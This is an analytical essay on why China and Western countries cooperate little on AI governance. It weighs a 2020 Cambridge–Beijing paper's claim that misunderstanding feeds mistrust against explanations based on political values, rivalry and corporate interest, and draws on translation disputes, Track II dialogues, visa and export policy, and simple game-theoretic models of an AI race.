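# Mistrust or Values: What Blocks AI Governance Cooperation Between China and the West

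## The 2020 paper and its case that misunderstanding feeds mistrust

China and Western countries develop most of the world's advanced artificial intelligence (AI), but they share few rules for it and do little joint work on its risks. Some scholars attribute this to opposed political values, others to rivalry between states or to companies that profit from that rivalry. Still others attribute much of it to mistrust, which they think comes partly from misunderstandings that better information could correct. ÓhÉigeartaigh, Whittlestone and colleagues (2020) argue cautiously for this last view in *Overcoming Barriers to Cross-cultural Cooperation in AI Ethics and Governance*.

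Seán ÓhÉigeartaigh, Jess Whittlestone and Yang Liu worked at the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence at the University of Cambridge, Yi Zeng at the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, and Zhe Liu at Peking University. All but Whittlestone also belonged to a China-UK research centre on AI ethics and governance in Beijing. Zeng has since become one of the leaders of CnAISDA, the AI safety institute that China founded in June 2025, according to *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026), a paper from MIRI, an American AI safety institute.

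The paper grew out of a two-day workshop in July 2019. The organisers' notice, CSER's *Cross-Cultural Trust for Beneficial AI (Invite only)*, gives one aim as "trust-building dialogue between China and the West". Scholars came from Cambridge and Bath, from the universities of Hong Kong, Peking, Fudan and Keio, from the Chinese Academy of Sciences and from the Berggruen Institute's China centre. They met under the Chatham House Rule, which lets participants use what they hear but not reveal who said it. The authors treat Europe and North America as one side and East Asia as the other, on the ground that these regions lead the technology and dominate the debate about its ethics. Yet their list of workshop institutions has no North American name on it, and their worked examples are nearly all about China. Japan and Korea come in mostly as a reminder that "Eastern" philosophy is not one thing.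 (The authors use "East" and "West" as shorthand and say that the labels are imperfect.)

The 2020 paper defines AI ethics as questions about how people should develop and deploy AI, given its possible effects on wellbeing and on values such as autonomy and dignity. It defines AI governance as the more practical work of making sure society uses AI ethically, through law or softer means such as standards and guidelines. Cross-cultural cooperation, as the paper uses the term, means groups from different cultures and nations working together so that AI benefits society. It does not require the same rules everywhere, and it includes deciding together which issues need a global rule and which can vary by country.

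### What the authors claim, and what they concede

Mistrust, misunderstanding and value differences are easy to confuse. Mistrust is the expectation that the other side will deceive or exploit its partner, or break an agreement. That expectation may be mistaken or well founded. A misunderstanding is a false or oversimplified belief about the other side's aims, laws or values. A fundamental value difference, such as one over the claims of the individual against the state, would remain even if both sides had all the facts right.

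ÓhÉigeartaigh and colleagues call mistrust "one of the biggest barriers" to cooperation on AI ethics and governance. They then argue that misunderstandings do more to undermine trust, "relative to fundamental disagreements, than is often supposed". This means that people underestimate the role of misunderstanding, which could be true even if disagreement over values does more damage. If, hypothetically, people blamed misunderstanding for 10% of the mistrust when it actually caused 30%, the argument would hold even though real disagreement caused the other 70%. The slogan "mistrust, not values" therefore overstates their thesis. Elsewhere in the paper they make the weaker claim that misunderstandings "at least partly" fuel the mistrust.

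The 2020 paper traces the mistrust between the United States and China to two sources. One is a history of political tension, sharper in recent years, which encourages people to describe AI development as a race. The other is the divergence of the two regions' philosophical traditions, which leads people to perceive irresolvable differences in values, for instance on data privacy. The paper adds several more recent irritants, including remarks by American officials. A deputy defence secretary wrote of AI that "we want to be the threat", and a State Department planner described China as the first great-power competitor "that is not Caucasian". Other irritants are uses of AI that rightly worry people, such as criminal risk scoring in the United States and the tracking of Uighur Muslims in China, so distrust of the Chinese government over the Uighurs does not come from misunderstanding.

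Distance, immigration restrictions and, above all, language are practical barriers too. Most Chinese researchers read English, as the computer scientist Andrew Ng pointed out in an interview the paper quotes, but few English speakers can follow Chinese work. In 2017 the technology company Tencent published a book on AI strategy that covered ethics and governance at length, but it got little attention in English.

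The authors concede a lot. They expect "deep and fundamental disagreements" to remain about the relationship between individual, society and state, about how closely the civil, private and military sectors should mix, and about specific questions of social policy. They think cooperation can survive these disagreements, partly because groups can back the same norm for different reasons. They also grant that powerful states and companies may have little incentive to cooperate, and that power relations and political tensions probably obstruct cooperation in addition to any clash of values or misunderstanding, but they leave the analysis of power to others.

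### Privacy, social credit and shared principles

The paper's first example is data privacy. Many Westerners assume that the Chinese care less about privacy and that Chinese rules are therefore lax. ÓhÉigeartaigh and colleagues respond that this claim is usually made in very broad terms and was already out of date. In November 2019 China's Ministry of Public Security banned 100 apps for failing data privacy standards, having investigated 683 that year. A month later the industry ministry listed 41 apps whose makers had to change how they handled data. Chinese scholars at the workshop said that people in China also misunderstand the West, because they tend to treat the United States as representative of all of it and so miss how much European privacy law differs from American law.

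Later events have supported the 2020 paper's case as far as companies are concerned. China's Personal Information Protection Law, which took effect in November 2021, requires consent or another legal basis for handling personal data. It allows fines of up to 5 per cent of a company's annual turnover, compared with 4 per cent under the European Union's data protection regulation.

China's privacy rules protect citizens less from the state than from companies. Fung and Etienne (2021), in *Confucius, Cyberpunk and Mr. Science*, compared the principles of a Chinese government expert committee with those of the European Union's expert group. Both sets include privacy, but they found that in Europe it means protection from companies and the state, whereas the Chinese guidelines are aimed at companies and malicious actors while the state "retains full access". That slightly overstates the difference,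 since China's 2021 law also covers state bodies. But those bodies need no consent for what their statutory duties require, and they can skip notifying people where notice would interfere with those duties. The enforcement cited in the 2020 paper fits this pattern, since all of it was against businesses and one of the enforcers was the police ministry. Western readers who thought China had no privacy rules were wrong, but dialogue will not change the view that Chinese citizens have much weaker protection against their own government, because that view is correct.

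The social credit system fits the paper's thesis better. Western media and politicians presented it as an Orwellian score for each of 1.4 billion people. ÓhÉigeartaigh and colleagues cite scholars who describe it instead as a messy collection of separate platforms, with many measures targeting fraud and local government corruption. They also quote the observation that democracies have blacklists and widespread surveillance too. They do not defend the system, and say there are probably genuine reasons for concern.

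Later research supports the 2020 paper on its main point. Drinhausen and Brussee (2021), in *China's Social Credit System in 2021*, a study for the Berlin institute MERICS, found no nationwide score for citizens and a system concerned mainly with whether companies obey regulations. The 2020 paper's remark that scores come mostly from financial institutions needs correcting, because city governments, of which Rongcheng's is the best known, have scored their own residents. Chinese courts also keep a blacklist of people who fail to comply with judgments, and those on it cannot buy plane or high-speed rail tickets. Although the single score was a myth, critics have a factual basis for objecting to the state's use of these lists to punish people.

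The authors also point to how much the published principles for AI have in common. The Beijing AI Principles of 2019, issued by Zeng's own institute, the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, include respect for "human privacy, dignity, freedom, autonomy and rights", wording that could appear in an EU document. This is the weakest of the examples, because it is easy to agree on general terms. The authors admit that countries may interpret and rank the same principles differently, and Fung and Etienne give instances of it. European requirements on fairness focus on individuals from groups defined by gender, ethnicity or disability, while the Chinese text under the same heading is about upgrading all industries and narrowing regional gaps. European AI "must" be fair, while Chinese developers should eliminate prejudice "as much as possible". Fung and Etienne trace the contrast to Confucian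 and Enlightenment traditions, though two short documents are thin evidence for such a broad explanation. Still, their comparison shows that countries can disagree while using the same words, just as a hostile translation can make them appear to disagree when they do not.

The 2020 paper's two shorter examples rest on other people's research. In 2019, Acharya and Arnold, of the Center for Security and Emerging Technology in Washington, concluded that widely reported American figures for Chinese public spending on AI research might be wrong by a factor of about ten. An error of that size could clearly feed a race, though the researchers called their findings provisional. The paper also cites a 2015 study of opinion surveys, edited by Johnston and Shen for the Carnegie Endowment, as evidence that Americans and Chinese hold various misperceptions of each other's national traits. That study predates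 most of the quarrel over AI, and people who misjudge the Chinese character may still be right about Chinese policy.

### One phrase in China's 2017 plan

The authors trace one misunderstanding from beginning to end. In July 2017 the State Council, China's cabinet, published a plan for developing AI up to 2030. The plan matters because it frightened people. Transformer's 2026 article *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, based on a later paper that ÓhÉigeartaigh co-wrote, dates American fears of losing an AI race to the plan's publication.

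According to the 2020 paper, in the Chinese text of the strategy China was to become "a primary AI innovation center of the world" by 2030. Some English versions, including DigiChina's *Full Translation* (2017), translated this as "the world's primary AI innovation center". Eric Schmidt, then executive chairman of Google's parent company Alphabet, went further in *Eric Schmidt Keynote Address at the Center for a New American Security* (2017). He told his Washington audience that he had "actually read" the strategy. He said the Chinese would have caught up by 2020 and would be better than the Americans by 2025, and that by 2030 "they will dominate the industries of AI".

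The original phrase, in the State Council's *新一代人工智能发展规划* (2017), is 世界主要人工智能创新中心, word for word "world main AI innovation centre". Chinese has no articles, and 主要 can mean "main", "major" or "primary", so grammar alone does not settle whether there is one such centre or several. The plan uses 主要 both ways. Near the start it mentions 世界主要发达国家, which DigiChina translates as "the world's major developed countries". A few pages later it says AI is to become the 主要 force behind industrial upgrading, which DigiChina translates as "the main driving force". The first example is the closer parallel because it also begins with 世界主要 ("world main"). "A major centre" is therefore probably the better reading, though the translators made no glaring error.

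The authors rely for that softer reading on workshop participants and on Fu (2019), in *Understanding the AI Challenge to Humanity*. Fu Ying is a former vice minister of foreign affairs, so she is not a neutral witness. She wrote "a major innovation center", but the authors attribute the stronger word "primary" to her. She blamed American fear partly on a misreading of the plan.

But the milder wording was available in English before she provided it. Two days after the plan came out, Xinhua's *AI development plan shows China's vision* (2017), from the state news agency, used "a major center for AI innovation" and included a vice minister's assurance that China did not mean to challenge the standing of other countries. The harsher wording also appeared in Chinese state media. A day before the Xinhua article, *China aims to build leading AI industry by 2030* (Wang, 2017), published by the state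 broadcaster CGTN with some input from Reuters, used "the world's premier AI innovation center".

The document's competitive aim depends little on the disputed phrase. In the same sentence, the State Council sets the goal that Chinese AI theory, technology and applications should reach a world-leading level overall by 2030. Elsewhere it wants China to build a first-mover advantage, occupy the "commanding heights" of AI technology and lead the world in new trends. It calls AI a new focus of international competition, in which China must hold the strategic initiative. Milder passages speak of China joining the world's front ranks, and the document frankly lists weaknesses in chips, algorithms and talent. ÓhÉigeartaigh and colleagues are right that the needs of the Chinese economy and society take up most of the document, but they play down the competitive aim too much, since it is clear in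 any translation.

The translation did not mislead Schmidt either. In the English text, the goal for 2025 is a world-leading level only in "some technologies and applications", a much weaker claim than "better than us", and the text does not say that China will dominate the industries of AI. Schmidt was urging Washington to adopt a national AI strategy and spend more on research, and he said "I don't care how we get there", whether through fear or leadership. With that purpose, he would have found enough to alarm his audience even in a perfect translation.

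A Western reader who read the whole plan carefully might end up more worried. The State Council expects AI to detect changes in what groups of people think and feel, and calls it irreplaceable for maintaining social stability. It wants a "new social credit system" that draws on AI and blockchain. In a separate section, it orders closer integration of military and civilian AI. The authors expect deep disagreement to last on these same subjects, the individual's relation to the state and the mixing of civil and military work.

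### From examples to a share of the mistrust

The cases establish that misunderstandings exist on both sides and that some of them reached influential people. But the thesis is about how much of the mistrust comes from misunderstanding, and judging that requires knowing how much of it would go away if the false beliefs did. A researcher could partly answer this by correcting the beliefs of a random half of a group of officials, on Chinese AI spending for example, and then comparing how far each half trusts the other country. ÓhÉigeartaigh and colleagues report no such test. They also have no measure of what is "often supposed", which they need for their comparison. They picked examples that illustrate misunderstanding, which is a reasonable way to show that a neglected cause deserves attention but cannot show how large its effect is.

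The authors weigh misunderstanding against fundamental disagreement, but they also name political tension between the two powers as a separate source of mistrust. Misunderstanding could therefore matter more than values and still matter little compared with the rivalry. It could also be as much a result of mistrust as a cause, since people who already fear a country tend to read its documents in the worst light. Schmidt's gloss on the 2017 plan looks more like that kind of reading than an innocent mistake about an article.

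Better information does not necessarily increase trust. The paper cites repeated failures to predict China's "liberalization (or lack thereof)" as one sign that the West misreads the country. But people who wrongly expected China to liberalize had been too trusting, and they trusted it less once they corrected the error.

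## How the paper would cooperate despite disagreement, and what became of its advice

ÓhÉigeartaigh and colleagues also argue in the 2020 paper that cooperation can survive disagreement about values, because many issues do not need a common rule and, where one is needed, the two sides can accept it for different reasons. This argument does not depend on how much of the mistrust comes from misunderstanding.

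The paper gives health care as an example of an issue that countries can handle separately. Different cultures weigh medical trade-offs differently, so AI in hospitals may need regional standards. Agreement matters for military AI, because automated systems that react faster than commanders can think could escalate a conflict before anyone intends it. Such systems might give each country an advantage while making all of them less safe. Agreement also matters when companies build a system in one region and sell it in another. The paper leaves both sides to draw up the full list of issues that need agreement together.

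### Agreement without shared principles

In 1995 the legal scholar Cass Sunstein described "incompletely theorised agreements", in which people who disagree about fundamentals still agree about a particular case. For example, two judges might both rule that the police need a warrant to search a phone, one because she thinks privacy is a natural right and the other because he fears corrupt police. John Rawls had a similar idea, the "overlapping consensus", which he set out in a 1987 article and developed in his book *Political Liberalism* (1993). He thought that people with different religions and moral outlooks could support the same political principles, each for reasons drawn from their own outlook. Rawls expects each group to have a deeper reason for its support, whereas Sunstein's judges can leave theirs unstated.

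The philosopher Charles Taylor applied Rawls's idea to human rights in 1996. Much Western thought bases rights on the individual person's special place in the universe. Buddhism does not, but Buddhists can arrive at the same rights from the duty to avoid causing harm. ÓhÉigeartaigh and colleagues take this as a sign that a well-grounded consensus across cultures is possible. But this is better evidence about philosophies than about governments. China signed the main treaty on civil and political rights in 1998 and has not ratified it. The paper also mentions the treaty banning nuclear weapons as a practical agreement that did not require shared ethics, but no country with nuclear weapons has joined it.

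Pak-Hang Wong objected in 2009 that norms of this kind risk becoming too thin to guide anyone, because each culture has to be able to accept them on its own terms. For example, according to the 2020 paper, China supported a ban on using fully autonomous weapons in battle but not on developing or producing them. A treaty vague enough to suit that position would let its signatories keep building them. Johnny Søraker, who favours practical agreements, conceded in 2006 that they might be fragile if they lack a substantial moral basis. ÓhÉigeartaigh and colleagues adopt his answer that a norm becomes sturdier when several moral traditions support it. They also agree with Wong that a consensus reached for reasons with little moral content would be worrying.

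The paper's answer can be tested against a specific proposal made in April 2026 by the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS), a series of meetings between leading Chinese and Western scientists. Tsinghua University's AI industry institute, AIR, published the London meeting's statement in Chinese and English in *Yoshua Bengio、姚期智、张亚勤:防范人工智能驱动的攻击行为对社会造成大范围危害* (2026). The scientists want governments and developers to agree on thresholds for how well a model can carry out cyberattacks. A model that reached a threshold would have to be tested before deployment, and its developer would delay wider release. The scientists want a legal compact to enforce this, not voluntary promises alone.

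This norm has enough detail for a developer to know what to do and when to wait. Governments could also support it for different reasons. An American official might want to protect hospitals and banks, and a Chinese official might care more about social stability. But they could then disagree about what to test for, since a government worried about stability might also want the tests to cover political speech.

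The claim about sturdiness is weaker. Several justifications make a norm last longer if each side accepts more than one of them. If each side accepts only one, and the norm works only while both comply, it fails as soon as either side drops its reason. Suppose that any reason has a 10% chance of losing its force in a given year, independently of the others. An agreement based on one reason shared by both governments then has a 10% chance of failing that year. If each government has a different single reason, the chance rises to 19%. It falls to about 2% if each government has two independent reasons of its own. Separate justifications also mean that neither side has to see the rule as the other's values imposed on it. The London scientists instead appealed to a fear that both governments have, of criminals and terrorists armed with powerful AI, and did not ask states to limit their own cyberweapons.

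### Whether experts can move governments

Even a sturdy norm changes little unless powerful states and companies adopt it. The paper's answer is epistemic communities, the political scientist Peter Haas's term for networks of experts whose shared understanding of a problem shapes policy. The paper cites Emanuel Adler's 1992 study of how arms control experts helped give American and Soviet officials a common understanding of the nuclear problem during the Cold War. It also cites Haas's account of how a network of ecological experts helped governments coordinate to protect the ozone layer.

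The paper also cites a case from the AI industry. Project Maven was a Pentagon programme that used AI to analyse footage. In 2018 more than 4,000 Google employees signed a letter opposing the company's involvement, and some resigned. Over 1,000 scholars backed them in an open letter. Google announced that it would not renew the contract, and it did not bid for a $10 billion defence cloud contract.

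The arms control case fits US-China rivalry best. The two Cold War governments distrusted each other and held opposed values, but they still signed treaties because each feared nuclear war. However, those governments owned the weapons and could count each other's missile silos from satellites. Private companies build most advanced AI and sell it for profit, and a satellite picture of a data centre does not show what its computers are doing. The ozone case fits less well because industry could find substitutes for the harmful chemicals, and no government expected those chemicals to decide its rank among the powers. Project Maven is hardly a case of international cooperation. It shows that protests by staff and academics can change what an American company does, but the Pentagon carried on with other contractors, and Chinese engineers have much less freedom to organise a similar protest against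 their own military.

IDAIS is probably the closest thing AI has to the Cold War networks. Yoshua Bengio and Andrew Yao, both Turing Award winners, founded it in October 2023 with Stuart Russell of Berkeley and Ya-Qin Zhang of Tsinghua. It is a Track II dialogue, in which experts meet unofficially, alongside or in place of government talks. Noema's *AI Safety Is A Global Public Good* likened it to the scientists' conferences that won the 1995 Nobel Peace Prize, though the magazine belongs to the Berggruen Institute, which hosted the third IDAIS meeting in Venice. In Beijing in March 2024, participants agreed on five red lines for AI, including autonomous self-replication. IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (2024), agreed in Venice that September, called for emergency preparedness and for research into independent ways of verifying safety claims.

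Their influence on governments is harder to find. Yaqi Li, in China Focus' *AI Governance Research as the Proving Ground for U.S.–China Cooperation* (2026), blames a split in Washington between the private foundations that pay for the dialogues with China and the think tanks concerned with security competition that shape the advice reaching Congress. The two groups seldom mix. Chinese participants work closer to their government, which gives them more influence at home, but Western colleagues cannot always tell whether they are speaking for themselves or for the state.

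American and Chinese officials have since discussed a system for notifying each other of AI incidents, according to Lim and Kok's *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety* (2026). The scientists' London statement had urged leading AI countries to share information about threats, but the officials may not have got the idea from it, since both groups were responding to the same dangers.

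### What academics could do themselves

The 2020 paper ends with four recommendations: joint research agendas, translation of key documents, conferences that alternate between continents, and joint or exchange programmes for PhD students and postdocs. Academics could do most of this on their own, and they largely did, except for the exchange programmes, which depend on visas.

The authors hoped that joint research would build the kind of expert community Haas describes. They suggested comparing what different cultures hope and fear from AI, checking the evidence for supposed differences in values, and working out how to share safety research and data. They expected safety and security to be easier to start with, because people everywhere care about them.

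ÓhÉigeartaigh and Zeng took their own advice in later workshops, which CSER's *The 3rd International Workshop on Cross-cultural AI Ethics and Governance* (2023) describes as building on the paper. Cambridge, the Chinese Academy of Sciences and Tsinghua helped to organise one in December 2021, called *Cross-Cultural Cooperation on Artificial Intelligence*. The next was held a year later and had speakers from Brazil, Russia and New Zealand, among others. Its programme, *The 3rd Cross-cultural AI Ethics and Governance workshop*, included questions for panellists about common values, risky fields and national priorities. Such broad questions may have made the meeting more inclusive, but they were unlikely to settle any specific dispute between China and the United States.

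Larger projects came closer to a joint agenda. According to *Strengthening global AI Safety*, more than 100 experts from 11 countries contributed to the Singapore Consensus of 2025, a list of priorities for safety research. Its successor, *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), has both Chinese and Western scientists on its steering committee and covers subjects such as how to assess the risk of losing control of an AI system. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) lists Zeng, Yao and Zhang as authors. The 2020 paper probably deserves little credit for this, since the rapid progress of AI after 2022 gave scientists enough reason to meet.

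Translation has also flourished. The paper recommended it partly to overcome the language barrier and partly because a good translation shows respect. It praised Jeffrey Ding, who was already translating Chinese AI documents in his newsletter, and Brian Tse, who had translated OpenAI's charter into Chinese. Tse went on to found Concordia AI in Beijing, which works with research institutions on both sides. The Brookings Institution and Tsinghua, which have run a separate Track II dialogue since 2019, published a glossary of AI terms in August 2024 with parallel American and Chinese definitions. The China Focus essay calls the glossary more precise than anything the American government has produced, but finds no mechanism for bringing its definitions into the work of NIST, the American standards agency.

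Language models can now translate a Chinese policy document in seconds. If the language barrier had been a major cause of mistrust, trust should have risen as the barrier fell, but there is little sign that it has. This evidence is not decisive, because other events reduced trust over the same years.

The case for moving conferences around was practical. Rotating them spreads the cost of travel, stops one country's visa rules from always keeping out the same people, and brings in local organisers. ICLR, a leading machine learning conference, was due to meet in Ethiopia in 2020 until the pandemic forced it online. In 2026 it met in Rio de Janeiro, where mainland China accounted for about 44% of the top 50 contributing institutions, as Ling reported in *‘Basically a Chinese racket’*. NeurIPS, another leading conference, chose Sydney for December 2026, with satellite meetings in Atlanta and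 Paris (NeurIPS, 2026). NeurIPS's *Future Meetings* lists Europe for 2027 and the western United States for 2028.

But NeurIPS would still be exposed to American politics at a new venue, because the Californian foundation that runs it must obey American law wherever the conference meets. In March 2026 the organisers announced that they would not review or publish work from institutions under American sanctions, and linked to a broad government database. According to the WIRED article *AI Research Is Getting Harder to Separate From Geopolitics*, the database included the Commerce Department's Entity List, which restricts exports to foreign organisations that the US government considers a security risk. Chinese professional bodies withdrew travel funding and called for a boycott.

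Four days later the organisers apologised and blamed a miscommunication with their lawyers. The corrected rule, in NeurIPS's *Institutional Eligibility*, excludes only people and organisations on a much narrower sanctions list and their affiliates. The Wire China's *The AI Science Separation* (2026) reported that the China Association for Science and Technology still refused to count NeurIPS 2026 papers as academic achievements.

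The episode supports the 2020 paper's view that misunderstandings feed mistrust, but it also suggests that correcting them may not restore trust. Even after the apology, Chinese scientists knew that an American institution could shut them out almost overnight.

### What governments blocked

The authors recommended exchange programmes because they thought researchers who work together early in their careers would cooperate more later. They knew of no joint PhD or exchange programme devoted to AI, and only one international fellowship focused on AI ethics and governance. They also endorsed a call for simpler and faster visas.

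American policy went the other way. On 29 May 2020, two weeks after the paper came out, President Trump's Proclamation 10043 barred Chinese graduate students and researchers with ties to institutions that support China's policy of military-civil fusion. President Biden kept the ban in force. Better information alone would probably not have prevented it, since the two countries really do disagree about mixing civil and military work.

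Scientists in the United States told The Wire China that visa restrictions hinder collaboration, as does the legacy of the China Initiative, a programme against economic espionage that ended up targeting mainly scholars of Chinese heritage. Ren Mengye, a computer scientist at New York University, said people worry about whether they should even give a talk at a Chinese university. A professor at a public university said it had become very hard to find applicants from Tsinghua or Peking University. The United States has a lot to lose from this, since the Carnegie Endowment (2025) cites studies of top papers showing that researchers originally from China contribute at least as much to American AI output as researchers from the United States.

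The figures for joint papers are less dramatic than these accounts. Marina Zhang of the University of Technology Sydney analysed 1.4 million publications and found that US-China partnership in AI peaked in 2019. But ETO, a Georgetown University project that tracks emerging technology, found that the number of jointly written AI articles had grown by 3%, and that each country was still the other's top partner. Both findings can be true, because the number of joint papers can grow while their share of a fast-growing field shrinks. Knight's *An analysis of 5,290 AI research papers at NeurIPS* found that 141 (2.7%) involved collaboration between American and Chinese labs, compared with 134 of 4,497 (3.0%) in 2024. Politics may not explain the whole decline in share, since the pandemic cut travel after 2019 and Chinese researchers now have more strong colleagues at home.

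In March 2025 the US government also acted against an institution behind the 2020 paper, putting Zeng's Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence (BAAI) on the Entity List. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Additions to the Entity List* (2025) accuses the academy of developing large AI models and advanced chips for defence purposes, but offers no evidence. Anyone sending it goods or technology covered by American export rules now needs a licence, which officials will refuse by default. BAAI replied that it publishes its research openly and has taken part in international dialogues on AI safety, as Cheng (2025) reported in *Beijing AI academy slams inclusion on US Entity List*. This does not refute the accusation, because an army can also use open research.

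The listing does not forbid joint papers or meetings. But ÓhÉigeartaigh and Kristy Loke wrote in The Wire China that it had complicated cooperation between the two countries, and that excluding Chinese institutions from the international network of AI safety institutes had further weakened the prospects. A cautious university may avoid a listed partner even where the law allows contact. The original NeurIPS rule of 2026 went further than the export controls and would have kept BAAI's researchers from publishing at the conference.

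## Three other explanations for the lack of cooperation

The visa ban and the Entity List case came from a government that saw China as a rival. ÓhÉigeartaigh and colleagues left rivalry and power for others to study, and few of those who have done so respond to the 2020 paper. Gabbott, in *The Bumpy Road Toward Global AI Governance*, discusses it at length and mostly agrees with it. Roberts, Hine and colleagues (2024), in *Global AI governance*, give a more systematic account of the obstacles but do not mention the 2020 paper. Most later writing about an AI race is only indirectly relevant to it.

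### Conflicting political values

All G20 members support fairness as a principle for AI. But Roberts and colleagues write that applying it to facial recognition "involves banning these technologies" in the European Union, while China, in the name of social stability, permits systems that recognise people's ethnicity. If they are right, governments can agree on fairness as a principle and still adopt opposite policies.

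Their wording on Europe is too strong. They were writing about a draft, and the AI Act that the EU adopted in 2024 bans only some uses of facial recognition. Police may not use it in real time in public places, except to find missing people and victims of certain crimes, to prevent terrorist attacks and other imminent threats to life, or to locate suspects in serious crimes. A court or independent authority must normally approve each use. The Act also forbids systems that infer a person's race from biometric data, with an exception for some sorting of lawfully acquired data, including by police. China's 2021 privacy law allows facial recognition equipment in public places only where public security requires it.

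So both sides restrict the technology but make exceptions for the police. The larger difference is that a European court can refuse a police request to use it, whereas Chinese courts answer to the Communist Party. Even after the correction, this remains a real disagreement about the individual and the state.

The United States objects more to what Chinese models will not say. The Trump administration complained in its 2025 AI Action Plan that Chinese models censor themselves to stay within political red lines, as The Wire China noted. *Inside China's mind on AI* (VandeHei, 2026) reports that Chen Yixin, China's intelligence chief, publicly warned in September 2026 of "cognitive warfare against China" using AI. Each government therefore sees a political threat in the kind of chatbot the other prefers.

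Some Americans conclude that democracies should work together to stay ahead of China rather than seek common rules with it. In a Harvard speech, *AI Diplomacy in a Divided World*, Kennedy (2025) urged the United States to "build a trusted alliance". Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed an "entente strategy" in 2024. In Transformer's summary, allied countries would develop AI quickly and restrict their rivals' access to chips. Authoritarian countries could then either become liberal democracies and share in the economic benefits or face a superior military. OpenAI told the Trump administration that its policies could help "American-led AI built on democratic principles" prevail over the authoritarian kind.

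The facial recognition example is not a strong objection to the 2020 paper. The paper predicted that such disagreements would last, and a rule about testing models for cyberattacks would not require China to change its policing or censorship. Shared values do not guarantee agreement either. Roberts and colleagues describe a European Union that favours new regulation, a United States that prefers to leave companies alone, and disputes within the G7 over what kind of international instrument to write.

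Gabbott offers them a different, less useful defence. He cites Joseph Chan of the University of Hong Kong, who argues that Confucianism can support human rights, and points out that the Universal Declaration of Human Rights mentions "duties to the community". But Western governments object to what the Chinese state does, and a more liberal reading of Confucius would not change that.

The case for a coalition of democracies is harder to answer because it does not depend on whether the two sides could agree on a text. Its supporters think that AI will bring power and that a Chinese victory in the AI race would be a disaster. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, wrote that in this race "the free world's very survival will be at stake". Someone who believes this may reject even a well-drafted safety rule if it gives China time to catch up.

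### Rivalry without misunderstanding

Roberts and colleagues divide the obstacles to cooperation into two kinds. First-order problems arise because no authority above states can enforce agreements, so each government has to guess what the others intend. AI adds to the tension because the same breakthrough can strengthen both an economy and an army. The United States restricted chip exports to hold back Chinese AI. At the UN Security Council's first meeting on AI, in July 2023, a Chinese delegate said these controls damaged the prospects for cooperation, an objection that did not rest on a misunderstanding of the policy.

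Second-order problems come from weak institutions. International bodies have multiplied since 1945, their mandates overlap, and they need agreement from more countries on harder questions. At least four organisations write technical standards for AI, so companies can choose the most convenient. China does not belong to the Global Partnership on AI, a group of governments, and no Chinese company belongs to the Partnership on AI, an industry-led body. UNESCO's 193 members adopted a recommendation on AI ethics in 2021, but fewer than a quarter had worked with UNESCO to implement it when Roberts and colleagues wrote.

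Even perfect mutual understanding would not create an enforcer or merge the standards bodies. But weak institutions may matter less for the most dangerous systems. Few places can build or regulate advanced AI, so Roberts and colleagues think a deal between China, the EU and the United States might be enough to control the main risks.

Whether trust could produce such a deal depends on what each side would gain by breaking it. As an illustration, two countries each decide whether to restrain their riskiest AI work or to race. The table uses invented numbers to show how well one of them does in each case.

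| | The other restrains | The other races |
|---|---|---|
| **Restrain** | 4 | 0 |
| **Race** | 3 | 2 |

Suppose the country thinks there is a probability *p* that the other will restrain itself. Restraint is then worth 4*p* on average, and racing 3*p* + 2(1 − *p*), or 2 + *p*, so restraint is better when *p* is above 2/3. At 50% confidence the country should race (2.5 against 2), and at 80% it should hold back (3.2 against 2.8). This is an assurance game, also called a stag hunt. Boris Babic and Brian Wong of the University of Hong Kong explore the comparison for AI in Policy Prompt's *The Middle Powers' Stag Hunt*. The 2020 authors are right that trust matters here, and removing a false suspicion could change what both countries do.

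If the payoff for racing alone rises from 3 to 5, racing is worth 2 + 3*p*, which is more than 4*p* for every possible *p*. Even a country certain that its rival will hold back does better by racing (5 against 4). Both therefore race and get 2 each, although both would get 4 if they held back. This is a prisoner's dilemma, and no amount of trust would change the outcome.

Verification can make trust useful again. Suppose inspectors catch cheating two times out of three, early enough for the other country to start racing too. A country that cheats then gets 5 a third of the time and 2 the rest of the time, an average of 3, the same as in the first table. The country that kept its word is better off, because it gets 2 instead of 0 whenever the inspectors catch the cheating. With these numbers, restraint is the better choice once *p* is above 40%, so verification also lowers the amount of trust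 the countries need. If the inspectors caught cheating less than a third of the time, racing would still always be the better choice.

It is hard to check whether a country is keeping to an AI agreement. Satellites cannot show what a data centre is computing, and tests of what a model can do are imprecise, as Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung point out in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026). They add that advanced AI might help to monitor agreements. Inspections thorough enough to work might expose secrets that each country wants to keep from the other, so governments would need some trust before they let inspectors in.

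Nobody can measure the real payoffs, and experts disagree about them. *The great AI game*, from the Austrian Institute for International Affairs (oiip), describes AI as "genuinely first-past-the-post" for the two superpowers, which implies a large prize for racing alone. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment, interviewed in *How China Thinks About AI* (Thompson, 2026), thinks the prisoner's dilemma is real but doubts that superintelligence, AI far more capable than people, would give one country a decisive advantage. Specialists in nuclear security have told him that they find such an advantage hard to believe. Lawfare also published the objection that knowledge about AI leaks, so a country that speeds ahead often speeds up its competitors too. But *China won't win the AI race*, a post on the forum LessWrong, notes that a gradual economic and military advantage can look like even more reason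 to race if nobody coordinates.

The winner of a race might also lose control of what it has built. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue in *Against racing to AGI* that racing is in nobody's interest, partly because cooperation has much smaller risks. If they are right, governments that race have misjudged the technology rather than each other. The 2020 paper's account of misunderstanding concerns cultures and countries, so it does not cover this mistake. But the joint safety research it recommends could help correct the mistake by persuading both governments that racing alone is worth 3 rather than 5.

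### Companies that gain from mistrust

In *An AI race for strategic advantage*, Cave and ÓhÉigeartaigh (2018) warned that talk of a race could encourage developers to cut corners on safety and could increase the risk of conflict. The 2020 paper traced such talk mainly to political tension, but ÓhÉigeartaigh's later work pays much more attention to the people who benefit from the talk.

In 2023 he told Gabbott, "If there is a race, it's between U.S. tech companies." He worried that these companies used the need to stay ahead of China as an excuse to move too fast. Gabbott's main example is Eric Schmidt, who exaggerated China's plan in a 2017 speech. Schmidt later chaired the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence and pressed the Pentagon to buy smarter software, while his venture capital firm invested in companies that won federal contracts.

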